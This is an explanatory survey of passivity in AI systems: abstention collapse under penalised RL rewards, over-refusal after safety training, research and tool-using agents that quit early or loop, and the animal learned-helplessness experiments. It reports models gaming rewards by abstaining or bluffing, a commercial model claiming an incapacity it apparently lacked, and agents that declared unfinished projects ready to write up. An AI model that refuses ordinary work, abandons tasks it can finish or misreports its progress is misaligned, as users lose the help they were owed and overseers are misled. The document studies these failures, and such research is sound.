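The reward p(1 − p) works only if something reliable determines which answers are right. If the system uses a majority vote and the writer produces a meaningless question, the question looks ideally difficult whenever half of the solver's answers happen to agree. Shafayat and colleagues mention a system that avoids this problem by writing programming tasks and running code to check the solutions. The incentives create a danger of drift, but we can't tell from these arguments how often it happens in practice.

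### Why entropy is a poor test for passivity

Low entropy alone does not make a model passive. The maths model trained with standard GRPO had an entropy of only 0.018, but it was more than twice as accurate as before training. Models can also be passive when their entropy is high, as were the maze agents that wandered among safe squares and the self-trained model that wrote random tokens before its stock answer.

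The usual entropy calculation can hide a stock answer because it averages over every token. Suppose a model writes 495 random tokens with an entropy of 3 each, then always gives the same five-token answer, which is the only part that matters. The average entropy is still 2.97.

Comparing final answers across different problems is more informative. A model that answers "0" to 64 unrelated questions has clearly stopped responding to them. But this check can miss other kinds of passivity. For example, a model could restate each problem in its own words without trying to solve it, and its entropy and mutual information could both still be high.

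## How does a language model learn to abstain from everything?

Language models often guess when they don't know an answer, partly because most tests and training rewards score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. One remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −L for an error. An ideal model then answers only when its chance of being right is above the break-even point of L/(1 + L). But training with this reward can produce a model that abstains from every question, including those it can answer.

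### Answering at a loss

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Xujun Che and colleagues study a model that chooses whether to answer a question before writing an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model is more than 82% likely to be right. If the model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 25% of the time, answering earns an average of 0.73 points on an easy question and loses 3.13 on a hard one.

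If 80% of the questions are hard, a model that answers everything loses 2.36 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 0.15 points per question. Abstaining from everything earns 0, which is almost as good, and the model doesn't have to learn which questions are easy.

### Why nothing pulls the model back

A language model can learn to abstain from everything even if the original model answered most questions and training includes the usual penalty for drifting away from it. Che and colleagues show why in three steps.

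1. Let a be the probability that the model answers. The network sets it through a score v, with a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and almost zero when a is close to 0 or 1.
2. If answering earns m points on average, the expected reward is a × m. The reward therefore pushes v with a force of a(1 − a) × m, which is downward when m is negative.
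3. The drift penalty, with strength β, pulls v back toward its original value v₀ with a force of a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v). This contains the same factor, a(1 − a), so both forces vanish as answering becomes rare.

The table shows the two forces for the example above, where m is −2.36, assuming that β is 0.01 and that the original model answered 88% of questions.

| Chance of answering | Push toward abstaining | Pull toward answering |
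|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

As the model becomes less likely to answer, the pull toward answering weakens more slowly than the push toward abstaining. The two eventually balance, but only when the chance of answering is tiny, about one in ten trillion in an example from Che and colleagues.

The drift penalty is weak because it is averaged over what the new model does. A model that always abstains never produces an answer, so it is penalized only for abstaining more often than the original. In the example, this penalty is 0.01 × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points, while abstaining avoids a loss of about 2 points. An entropy bonus weakens in the same way. A penalty averaged over the *original* model's behaviour would work better, because it grows without limit as answering becomes rare, but standard training doesn't use it.

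The same equations give the speed of the collapse. When a is small, v falls at a rate proportional to a, and a itself shrinks in proportion to a², which gives

a(t) = 1 / (1/a₀ + k|m|t)

Here a₀ is the starting probability, t is training time and k is the learning rate. Each halving of a takes twice as long as the one before. The average reward is a × m, so it rises toward zero as the model stops answering. An engineer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement.

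### Why the model loses easy questions too

Answering an easy question earns points, so the reward should push the model to keep answering easy questions. Che and colleagues prove that this would happen if every question had its own score v. If the drift penalty were also weak, the model would follow the break-even rule almost exactly.

In a neural network, however, the same weights handle different questions. The researchers represent this with a score that has two parts, a general tendency to answer and a signal of how likely the model is to be right. Training on hard questions lowers the general tendency, which makes the model less likely to answer easy questions too. The signal can eventually separate easy questions from hard ones, but only slowly because its range is limited.

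In their analysis, collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, questions share a limited signal of this kind, and abstaining is an action the model chooses during training.

### The collapse in a real model

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with short factual questions. They built a training set in which 80% of the questions were hard for the model (15–35% accuracy) and the rest were easy (at least 90% accuracy). The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could directly measure its probability of answering.

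They then tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. In all three runs, the median chance of answering them fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training. They sampled 256 forced answers to each question, and in each run accuracy stayed reliably above break-even on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

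Paired control runs, one for each seed, show that the hard questions caused the collapse. Each control used the same questions, randomness and drift penalty, but had no reward signal from the hard questions. In the controls, the median chance of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every check. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the gradient from the drift penalty was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

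This is strong evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real network, although the proofs don't cover ordinary language models, whose answers and refusals share all their weights. The evidence doesn't show how often the collapse happens in practice. The researchers chose the questions so that answering would lose points, and they didn't test free-form refusals.

### A late recovery

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps, although it began cautiously, answering only about half of the questions it knew. Its chance of answering then stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 steps. It started answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943.

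By the end, the larger model's median chance of answering an easy question was back to 1, but the average was only 0.65, so it was still refusing many of them. The theory predicts this kind of recovery, because the rare answers to easy questions keep earning points and slowly strengthen the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones. The three runs of the smaller model showed no recovery in 8,000 steps. With only one run at the larger size, we can't tell whether size made the difference.

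### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO can also change which questions the model learns to answer. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer that loses 4.5 points. The group's average is −0.56 and its standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. The advantage would be the same if the error had lost only 1 point. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65.

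Once the model rarely answers, the size of the penalty for wrong answers stops mattering, and the break-even accuracy, above which training encourages answering, becomes 50% whatever the designer intended. With a penalty of 4.5, Che and colleagues calculate that training would encourage rare answers on questions the model gets right 50–82% of the time, although these answers lose points on average. On questions below 50%, training would keep pushing the model toward abstention.

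When the model has a 0.1% chance of answering on each attempt, all eight attempts abstain in 99.2% of groups, and those groups give no training signal. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones, but this doesn't prevent the collapse, because the remaining groups push the model in the same direction as before. The system also has to generate far more attempts to find groups that give a signal.

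### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question, and the system also produces a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. After training, engineers set a threshold, and the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below it.

The reward for confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the model's stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a question the model answers with accuracy p, the average reward is highest when c equals p. Its slope with respect to c is 2(p − c), so whenever c differs from p, training pushes it back toward p on average. The model still answers every question when it is cautious, so caution does not weaken this correction.

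Used alone, this reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The researchers fix this by adding 2 points for a right answer, which raises the average for answering honestly to 1.39. They prove that any bonus above 1 point is enough.

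In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to 78–81%, and its overall accuracy rose from 43% to about 69%. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of easy questions and reached 94% overall accuracy. The repair avoided the collapse, although the smaller model still abstained on about a fifth of the easy questions.

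The confidence came from a small extra layer that read the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words. The reward for right answers was also larger than in the collapsed runs, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

*Knowing When to Quit* also leaves the decision to abstain until after training. As the model writes, a small added network estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and stops the model when the estimate falls below a threshold. On difficult maths problems, the language model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the method stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the alternatives tested. The language model itself doesn't learn to abstain, so this form of collapse can't occur.

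### Predicting the collapse from accuracy

Bottman and Oblomkov, whose logic-puzzle experiments showed how models learn to bluff, treat bluffing and abstaining as the same problem because in both cases the model can take a guaranteed payoff instead of making a risky attempt. They predict abstention by applying the break-even rule to the model's average accuracy before training.

They tested this with a small Qwen model on grade-school maths problems. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so the predicted critical penalty was 2.34. Before training, it abstained on 2% of problems. The table shows how often it abstained after 100 training steps.

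| Penalty for an error | Accuracy needed | Runs | Problems the model declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.87 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This was suboptimal because answering them would have earned points despite the penalty.

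At a penalty of 2.93, the model started below the 75% accuracy needed to break even but kept answering, and its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. It seems to have avoided total abstention by getting better at the problems, not just by declining the harder ones, since accuracy also rose to 79% in the low-penalty runs, where it declined almost nothing. At a penalty of 9.36, accuracy reached only 77–80%, well short of the 90% needed, before the model stopped answering.

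The pattern matches the prediction, but the evidence near the threshold is limited to one run on either side. Bottman and Oblomkov also didn't repeat their control with random rewards for abstention, so they haven't directly shown that improvement caused the rescue. Across their seven sets of experiments, which also cover logic puzzles and computer code, no run that started above the predicted threshold ended in collapse.

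Their logic-puzzle models also kept the ability to tell whether a statement followed from the given facts, though they had stopped using it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to read this from the model's internal activity. In the ten collapsed models they tested, the same classifier still ranked a statement that followed above one that didn't 92–99% of the time.

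### Do the two studies agree?

The studies largely agree on what starts the collapse. Both predict that a model will drift toward abstention when its average accuracy on its training questions is below L/(1 + L). In both, this average matters more than accuracy on a particular question, since models stopped answering even questions they could easily get right.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that a stronger reward for trying can cause a similar spillover in the opposite direction. They rewarded two coding models for finding bugs, and at the highest reward the models began labeling many correct programs as buggy. The models recognized 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct before training, but only 45% and 52% after 100 steps.

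In Bottman and Oblomkov's account, a model can escape collapse if its accuracy rises before its attempts run out. Che and colleagues mostly treat accuracy as fixed, but they also analyse a model that can improve. In their simulation, it learned too little from its few remaining answers to prevent the collapse. The two results are compatible because Bottman and Oblomkov's successful run started just below the threshold, while Che and colleagues placed their models far below it.

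They also differ on whether the collapse is permanent. Bottman and Oblomkov say it looks permanent once the attempts die out, but their abstention runs lasted only 100 steps. The larger model in Che and colleagues' experiment did recover, but it took more than 6,000 steps, which is too late to be useful in most practical training runs.

Low average accuracy is fairly common on difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each error. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Newer models may do better, and training on easier questions would avoid the problem. But a seemingly moderate penalty for errors can still be too high for the questions used.

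### Paying for abstention without causing collapse

Many training schemes give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this fixes the break-even accuracy at 50%, however difficult the training questions are. Results with these rewards have been mixed. Che and colleagues cite two systems, TruthRL and TIAR, that reduced false answers without runaway refusal, and suggest that the training questions were easy enough for answering to earn points on average.

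*KARL* (2026), however, reports that the same fixed rewards led a model to abstain too much early in training and then collapse. It attributes this to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. If six attempts in a group are wrong and two abstain, the average reward is −0.75, so abstaining has an advantage of +0.75. Abstaining has an advantage in these groups whenever its reward is higher than the reward for an error. Groups that include right answers can discourage abstaining, but a model that is still weak at the task produces few of them.

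One solution is to let the model improve before making abstention attractive. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, KARL's training lets the model explore first, then teaches it when to abstain in a separate stage. Their own logic-puzzle experiments support this order. A model trained for 100 steps with a generous reward for honest attempts stayed 89–99% honest after they cut the reward. When they used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to 6–48% before recovering.

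Another solution adjusts the reward for abstaining to the model's accuracy on each question. In *TIAR*, the reward is 1 if every sampled answer is wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right. This discourages abstaining on easy questions, where it is as bad as a wrong answer. On questions the model never solves, though, abstaining is worth as much as a right answer, so the model has little reason to keep trying. A model trained this way may learn well which questions it currently can't answer, but be slow to learn how to answer them.

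A designer can also reward abstention only where it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov describe work by Song and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unsolvable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training set and rewarding refusal only on those reversed this effect. Refusing a solvable problem earned no reward, so refusing everything was no longer a safe choice. The method requires knowing in advance which problems are unsolvable, and it doesn't teach a model to decline solvable problems that are beyond its ability.

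*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate fixed rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This fits the threshold account if the larger models were more accurate, since the reward for abstaining can be higher before a more accurate model stops answering.

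### Refusals learned from safety training

Models also learn to refuse requests that look harmful, and early assistants often refused too much. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

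Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and researchers measure it by counting refusals on safe prompts that often resemble unsafe ones. Bottman and Oblomkov cite two 2026 studies in which refusals learned on harmful prompts spread to harmless ones. In one, by Lu and colleagues, this happened when the two kinds of prompt depended on the network's weights in similar ways. In Che and colleagues' experiment, hard questions worsened results on easy ones through the same kind of sharing. But over-refusal is usually selective, so a model that declines some harmless requests hasn't necessarily begun to collapse.

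*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes selective abstention in an unnamed commercial model. The model readily analysed other companies, but when asked to analyse its own provider in a similar way, it replied that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness in animals, and suggests that training with human feedback made the model stop using an ability it still had.

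The evidence comes from Lee's own conversations in Korean, including an 86-turn session. Lee sorted the replies into refusals, normal performance and statements about the model's role. Refusals clustered around topics involving the provider and its policies, and often occurred together with statements about the model's role.

This design can show that a model refused one request and fulfilled a similar one, but not why. Lee selected conversations because they contained such refusals, and repeatedly confronted the model with its contradictions. Earlier refusals also stayed in the conversation and could have encouraged later ones. The provider's hidden instructions or a separate filter could produce the same behaviour without any effect of training. The model may also really have lacked the internal documents it mentioned.

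Lee also offers a formula in which refusal becomes more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds the model's competence. But Lee infers both quantities from the conversation and the model's replies, so the formula can't independently explain those replies. Lee says the study makes no causal claims. To test the training explanation, researchers would need to give the same requests, in fresh conversations, to one model before and after safety training.

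## Do language-model agents give up during a task after repeated failure?

Language-model agents sometimes abandon tasks they could have finished, but there is little direct evidence that repeated failure makes them stop. They seem to persist with approaches that don't work at least as often.

### How failure can change behaviour without training

During a task, the weights stay fixed, and the model chooses each action from its instructions and the record of what has happened so far:

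π(next action | instructions, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

Here π is the policy, each a is an earlier action, and each o is the result the agent observed. Training changes π, but a failure during a task only adds to the text after the bar. That text can make the model more likely to try another tool, repeat the failed action or stop.

A new conversation normally starts without a record of earlier attempts, but some systems save one. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), agents receive records of earlier attempts at related tasks, sometimes condensed into a list headed "Avoidance Rules". A new agent can therefore start with a record of other agents' failures.

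### Does a record of failure make an agent worse?

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions or their error messages, and 6.7% of the time when these made up at least 40% of its history.

Hard tasks could cause much of this gap, because they produce more errors and are less likely to end in success. The researchers therefore kept the state of the simulation and the number of remaining actions the same, and inserted either failed turns or neutral text of equal length. The failed turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did, which is only about a tenth of the 33-point gap.

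*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a related effect. After an agent takes a step off the usual route to a solution, its next step is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the route too. If the risk were normally 10%, it would rise to about 33% after an off-route step. Detours would then last about 1.5 steps on average, so most would still be short.

Neither result shows that agents quit, because an agent can also fail by trying the wrong things until it runs out of steps. A direct test would make several copies of a run from the same point, insert a different number of failures into each, and let the agent stop if it chose to. Some tasks would have to be impossible, so that stopping was sometimes correct.

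### Research agents that stopped trying

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains the most striking descriptions of agents giving up. Its system uses language-model agents to carry out research projects. One agent plans the experiments, others run them, and another checks the results. A dispatcher, also a language model, reads the project's files and decides which agent works next.

In some cases, an agent dropped an idea because the first experiment gave a negative result. Sun and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, since first experiments usually fail, often because of a small bug.

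Giving up could also spread through the system. After agents repeatedly abandoned their work, the dispatcher started to question whether the project should continue. It stopped to wait for a human decision, although it already had everything it needed to go on, and so wasted a night of computing time. Sun and colleagues call this "learned helplessness", but the name doesn't show that it has the same cause as in animals.

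Agents sometimes gave up in a way that looked like progress. After several failed attempts, an agent would declare the project ready to write up, and the system would produce a manuscript even though key experiments were unfinished. Someone who checked only whether the system was still producing work would not have noticed that the agent had given up.

These are anecdotes, without counts or a comparison with projects that had fewer failures. Some of the stops may also have a simpler explanation. The dispatcher is supposed to ask the user for help when an agent fails repeatedly, and it may have applied that rule too readily.

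Sun and colleagues are also inconsistent about how serious premature abandonment is. One of their tables lists it as visible and fixable by adding a review loop, but another lists it among the failures that the system can neither notice nor fix.

### How often do research agents stop early?

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight models and used an AI judge to look for 45 kinds of failure in the 800 runs. The judge found premature termination, which the researchers define as giving up at the first sign of trouble, in 129 runs (16.1%) and persistence with a dead end in 162 (20.2%).

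| Model | Stopped too early | Persisted with a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7% | 11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9% | 15% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44% | 27% |

The models that quit more easily also tended to persist more with dead ends, with a correlation of about 0.7. With only eight models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some models are worse at judging when to stop, rather than simply too quick to quit.

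The models didn't all run in the same software, and only GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, so its high rate may not be due to the model alone. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in these two categories than in most others, because the judge has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

The 16.1% doesn't measure how often agents give up after *repeated* failure. In Fei and colleagues' example of premature termination, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, before anything had gone wrong. It had written a hypothesis but no code, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction," as if it were in a chat where a user would reply.

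In another run, Qwen3.7-Max made a similar mistake. It started its forecasting models in the background, asked what the user would like next, and ended its turn. No user was there to answer, and the software shut down the unfinished job.

A third run is closer to giving up after failure. The agent's score was its average result on six problems. It was doing very badly on one, at −12.1, and correctly identified this as the main thing lowering its score. After one more failed attempt, it decided that the available data limited what it could achieve on that problem. It spent the rest of its effort on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that result from 0.38 to 0.79.

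That improvement added only 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1. The agent kept working but had given up on the worst problem, which mattered most to the average.

### Stopping after a single error

Agents that use software tools can stop even sooner. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 tasks in simulated apps, such as messaging, shopping and flight booking, that sometimes produced temporary errors. GPT-5.1 completed 19% of the tasks, compared with 55% for Gemini 3 Flash and 94% for human volunteers.

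In one task, GPT-5.1 had to like a friend's latest post. It found the post, but the app returned a network error with an instruction to try again. GPT-5.1 told the user that it couldn't complete the action and stopped. The correct solution was to speed up the network with another tool and then try again.

Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and consider it a major reason for GPT-5.1's low score. But their figures suggest that failed tool calls can't explain most of its failures. GPT-5.1 averaged about 0.33 failed tool calls per task, so at most a third of its tasks included one. It failed 81% of tasks, so in nearly half of all tasks it failed without a failed tool call.

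GPT-5.1 also made only about three tool calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash made eleven. GPT-5.1 seems to do too little in general, not just after errors.

### Agents that keep repeating themselves

Other agents keep trying but learn little from their failures. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three small models on live websites. 10.4% of GPT-5 nano's failures came from repeating the same action more than three times, and 34.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page.

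These actions have no effect, but the agent was probably still attempting the task. Aghzal and colleagues attribute the problem to poor understanding of the page. When they let the agents make a new plan after getting stuck, the agents succeeded substantially more often, so experiencing failure can also help an agent.

Stronger models can also keep repeating a failed approach. In *LEAF* (2026), agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 controlled robots and were told only whether each attempt had succeeded. In one task, a weighted card tipped off a shelf because the agent had slid it from the wrong end. The agents repeated this mistake in 10 of 11 retries. In a box-stacking task, they repeated the choice that had caused the failure in 15 of 17 retries. They usually changed only the speed or slightly adjusted the position.

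Fresh agents that were told the hidden cause succeeded in 75–100% of runs, so the original agents could have carried out the right movements but didn't work out what to change.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a broader study of 900 agent runs, identified four main types of failure, and giving up was not one of them. The four included acting on guesses and replacing missing information with something plausible, which are closer to trying too hard than to giving up.

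Persistence also depends on the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how long models stuck with a goal after a better one became available. People tend to stick with the old goal for too long. GPT-5 was even more persistent than people and completed fewer goals than it might have, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as people.

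### Agents that act when they should stop

If agents generally gave up too easily, they should be good at recognising when a task can't or shouldn't be done. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other differed by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that meant the agent should refuse or ask a question.

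On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. When the instructions contradicted each other, the rates were 90% and 41%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks where it should have held back, passing 79.0% of them and 76.5% of the others.

These agents were too willing to continue, often despite having the information they needed to stop. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had already shown the agent what was wrong.

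Three models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, appear in both Liu and colleagues' study and Li and colleagues' study. Some of Liu and colleagues' tasks come in pairs, with a critical tool that works in one version and fails in the other. Among the pairs where a model could do the working version, GPT-5.1 correctly held back 95.8% of the time when the tool failed, compared with 68.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the scores imply that GPT-5.1 completed only about two thirds of the working versions, while Gemini 3 Flash completed about nine tenths.

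GPT-5.1 does well when a tool has really failed and badly when an error is temporary, possibly because it tends to stop when something goes wrong. The tasks researchers choose partly determine whether that tendency looks like good judgement or giving up.

Each of Liu and colleagues' tasks contains one problem, so their results don't show what an agent does after many failures. But the results make it unlikely that today's agents have a general bias toward inaction.

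### Why might an agent stop early?

An agent may stop because it is running out of time or because its history has become too long to use well. Fei and colleagues gave each run a fixed budget and say they can't rule this out as a cause of early stopping. But these limits don't explain the run that ended after 65 seconds or GPT-5.1 stopping after a single network error.

In a chat, a model should often do one step and then wait for the user. A model trained mainly on conversations may do the same when it is supposed to work alone. Rewarding short answers could have a similar effect, since a length penalty can favour brevity on problems the model can't solve. In either case, the model would have learned during training to stop early, and an error during a task would only trigger the habit. Testing this would require comparing otherwise similar models trained with different rewards.

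Language models learn from text in which people get tired, lose hope and quit, so they might imitate this after a long record of failure. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) analysed 13,780 pieces of reasoning from agents that had chosen to end an episode. Agents that stopped early tended to give impulsive reasons, while those that stopped later wrote more about fatigue and whether continuing was worth it.

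This fits the idea that agents imitate human writing, since a model with fixed weights doesn't wear out. But the agents' stated reasons may not be the real ones. The agents were also deciding whether to keep delaying or make a claim that ended the episode, not whether to retry a failed task.

**A correct judgement.** Sometimes an agent stops because the task really is hopeless. Suppose 90% of network errors are temporary and the rest are permanent. If an error is temporary, each retry has an 80% chance of working. The agent's best estimates then change as follows:

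| Failed retries so far | Chance that the error is temporary | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72% |
| 1 | 64% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |

Stopping before the first retry would be a mistake here, but stopping after the third could be sensible. Quitting is therefore more likely to be wrong after a single failure than after many, when the agent may be using the evidence well.

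Researchers can show that an agent gave up too soon only if they know it could still have succeeded. Li and colleagues know this because each of their tasks has a worked-out solution. This is much harder to determine in Sun and colleagues' research projects, where an abandoned idea might never have worked.

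## Is this the same thing as learned helplessness?

Learned helplessness is an animal's failure to escape avoidable harm after earlier harm it could not control. Researchers have also used the term for AI agents that give up, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. The animal experiments depend on varying whether the animal has control, and few studies of passive agents do this.

### The dogs in the harness

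Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the first group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, each of which they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group, called yoked controls, received shocks of the same length as the first group's, but their panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

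A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The shock lasted until the dog jumped the barrier or 50 seconds had passed.

| Earlier experience | Average failures to escape | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The same shocks without control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
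| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Lack of control can explain the difference between the first two groups, but shock alone can't, because both had endured the same amount. A week later, five of the six helpless dogs still failed on every trial. Earlier work had found no such effect in dogs that first entered the box 48 hours after the shocks, so failing in the box may have prolonged the six dogs' passivity.

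Seligman and Maier also found that early success protected dogs from helplessness. Dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier still escaped normally after 64 inescapable shocks in the harness. Dogs whose first shocks in the box were inescapable were not protected.

### Two explanations

Seligman and Maier's explanation was that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. An animal has control over a shock if an action changes the chance that the shock ends:

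control = P(shock ends | action) − P(shock ends | no action)

Suppose the shock has a 90% chance of ending within a second if the dog presses the panel and a 20% chance if it doesn't, a difference of 70 percentage points. For a yoked dog, both chances might be 20%, so the difference is zero. On this account, the yoked dog learns that it has no control, expects the same in the new box, and sees no reason to try.

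The second explanation is that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged shock, and that an animal can learn it *has* control, which suppresses the reaction. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how this works in rats. Prolonged shock excites serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which leads to passivity and fear. If the rat can end the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

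Both explanations predict what the dogs did, because both say that shock causes passivity only when the animal has no control.

### The rats with a silenced brain region

In 2005, Amat and colleagues ran an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. They shocked rats on the tail, and some of the rats could end the shocks by turning a wheel. During the shocks, the researchers silenced the prefrontal region in some of the animals. If helplessness comes from learning that actions don't matter, rats with a working wheel shouldn't learn it, and silencing the region shouldn't make them passive. But if passivity is the default reaction and control has to suppress it through this region, rats with the region silenced should become passive even when their wheel works.

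Baratta and colleagues recount that the silenced rats learned to turn the wheel as fast as the others. But later, in a different box, they became passive and were as bad at escaping as rats that had never had control.

Silencing the region made no difference to rats whose wheels did nothing, though it should have protected them if rats needed the region to learn that they were powerless. This counts against one possible defence of the original explanation, that silenced rats with working wheels didn't notice their control and so learned that they had none. In a later experiment, Amat and colleagues activated the region during inescapable shocks, and those rats escaped well afterwards although they had never had control. Maier and Seligman themselves adopted the second explanation in 2016.

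The newer account also explains why the effects of inescapable shock in animals usually fade within two or three days, which is about how long the serotonin cells stay oversensitive. The original account didn't explain this, since there is no obvious reason for a learned expectation to fade so quickly.

Most of this evidence comes from male rats. Baratta and colleagues report that control doesn't protect female rats, although they learn to turn the wheel as well as males do. The females seem to learn it as a habit, through a different circuit. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal region, control protected females too.

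### Lack of control or lack of reward?

When people lose control, they usually also get less reward for their efforts, so either change could make them give up. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley cite an experiment by Teodorescu and Erev (2014) in which how often rewards came mattered more than control.

In that experiment, 120 students chose a key from a grid 100 times. Trying a new key always took away 1 point but gave 11 points with probability p, for an average gain of 11p − 1. Choosing an old key gained nothing. Half of the students were yoked to a partner for the first 50 choices. They received the 11 points whenever their partner did, whichever key they chose, but still lost a point for trying a new one. For the last 50 choices, they had normal control.

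With p at 0.1, exploring was barely worthwhile, and students did less of it over time whether or not they had control, trying new keys about 70% of the time at first and about 40% by the end. With p at 0.2, students who had control throughout kept exploring about 70% of the time. The yoked students fell to about 40% and still explored less after they regained control, although the difference was no longer clear in the last 25 choices. When every new key gave a reward, the yoked students recovered as soon as they regained control.

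The students' sense of control didn't explain this pattern. At p = 0.2, where the yoked students gave up, the two groups perceived about the same amount of control.

Teodorescu and Erev suggest that people judge an option by recalling a few past attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1 and someone recalls three at random, all three will be failures 73% of the time. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which early failures stop a person from gathering more evidence, except that here the person may have had successes and not recalled them.

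Hew and Bramley's own experiment suggests the opposite. They asked 93 people to keep a slider inside a target zone by adjusting two other sliders that influenced it. During practice, some people's adjustments had weak, unpredictable effects. Everyone had good control in the test, but people who had practised with poor control made about 4.6 fewer adjustments. A smaller target zone, which made rewards harder to get, had no detectable effect on how often people acted.

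These two results leave it unclear whether lack of control matters in people beyond its effect on reward. Hew and Bramley say that the size of the zone is an imprecise way to vary reward, and their poor-control condition also added random noise.

Reward is the simpler explanation for inaction in most of the agents described so far. A standard reinforcement learning agent learns which actions lead to more reward and does not separately estimate whether it has control.

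### Twin copies of a language model

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated the yoked design with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Plasticity here means how fast a model learns from further training. Because the copies are identical at the start, using them removes a weakness of the animal experiments, in which the outcomes always fit the behaviour of the animal with control better than that of its partner.

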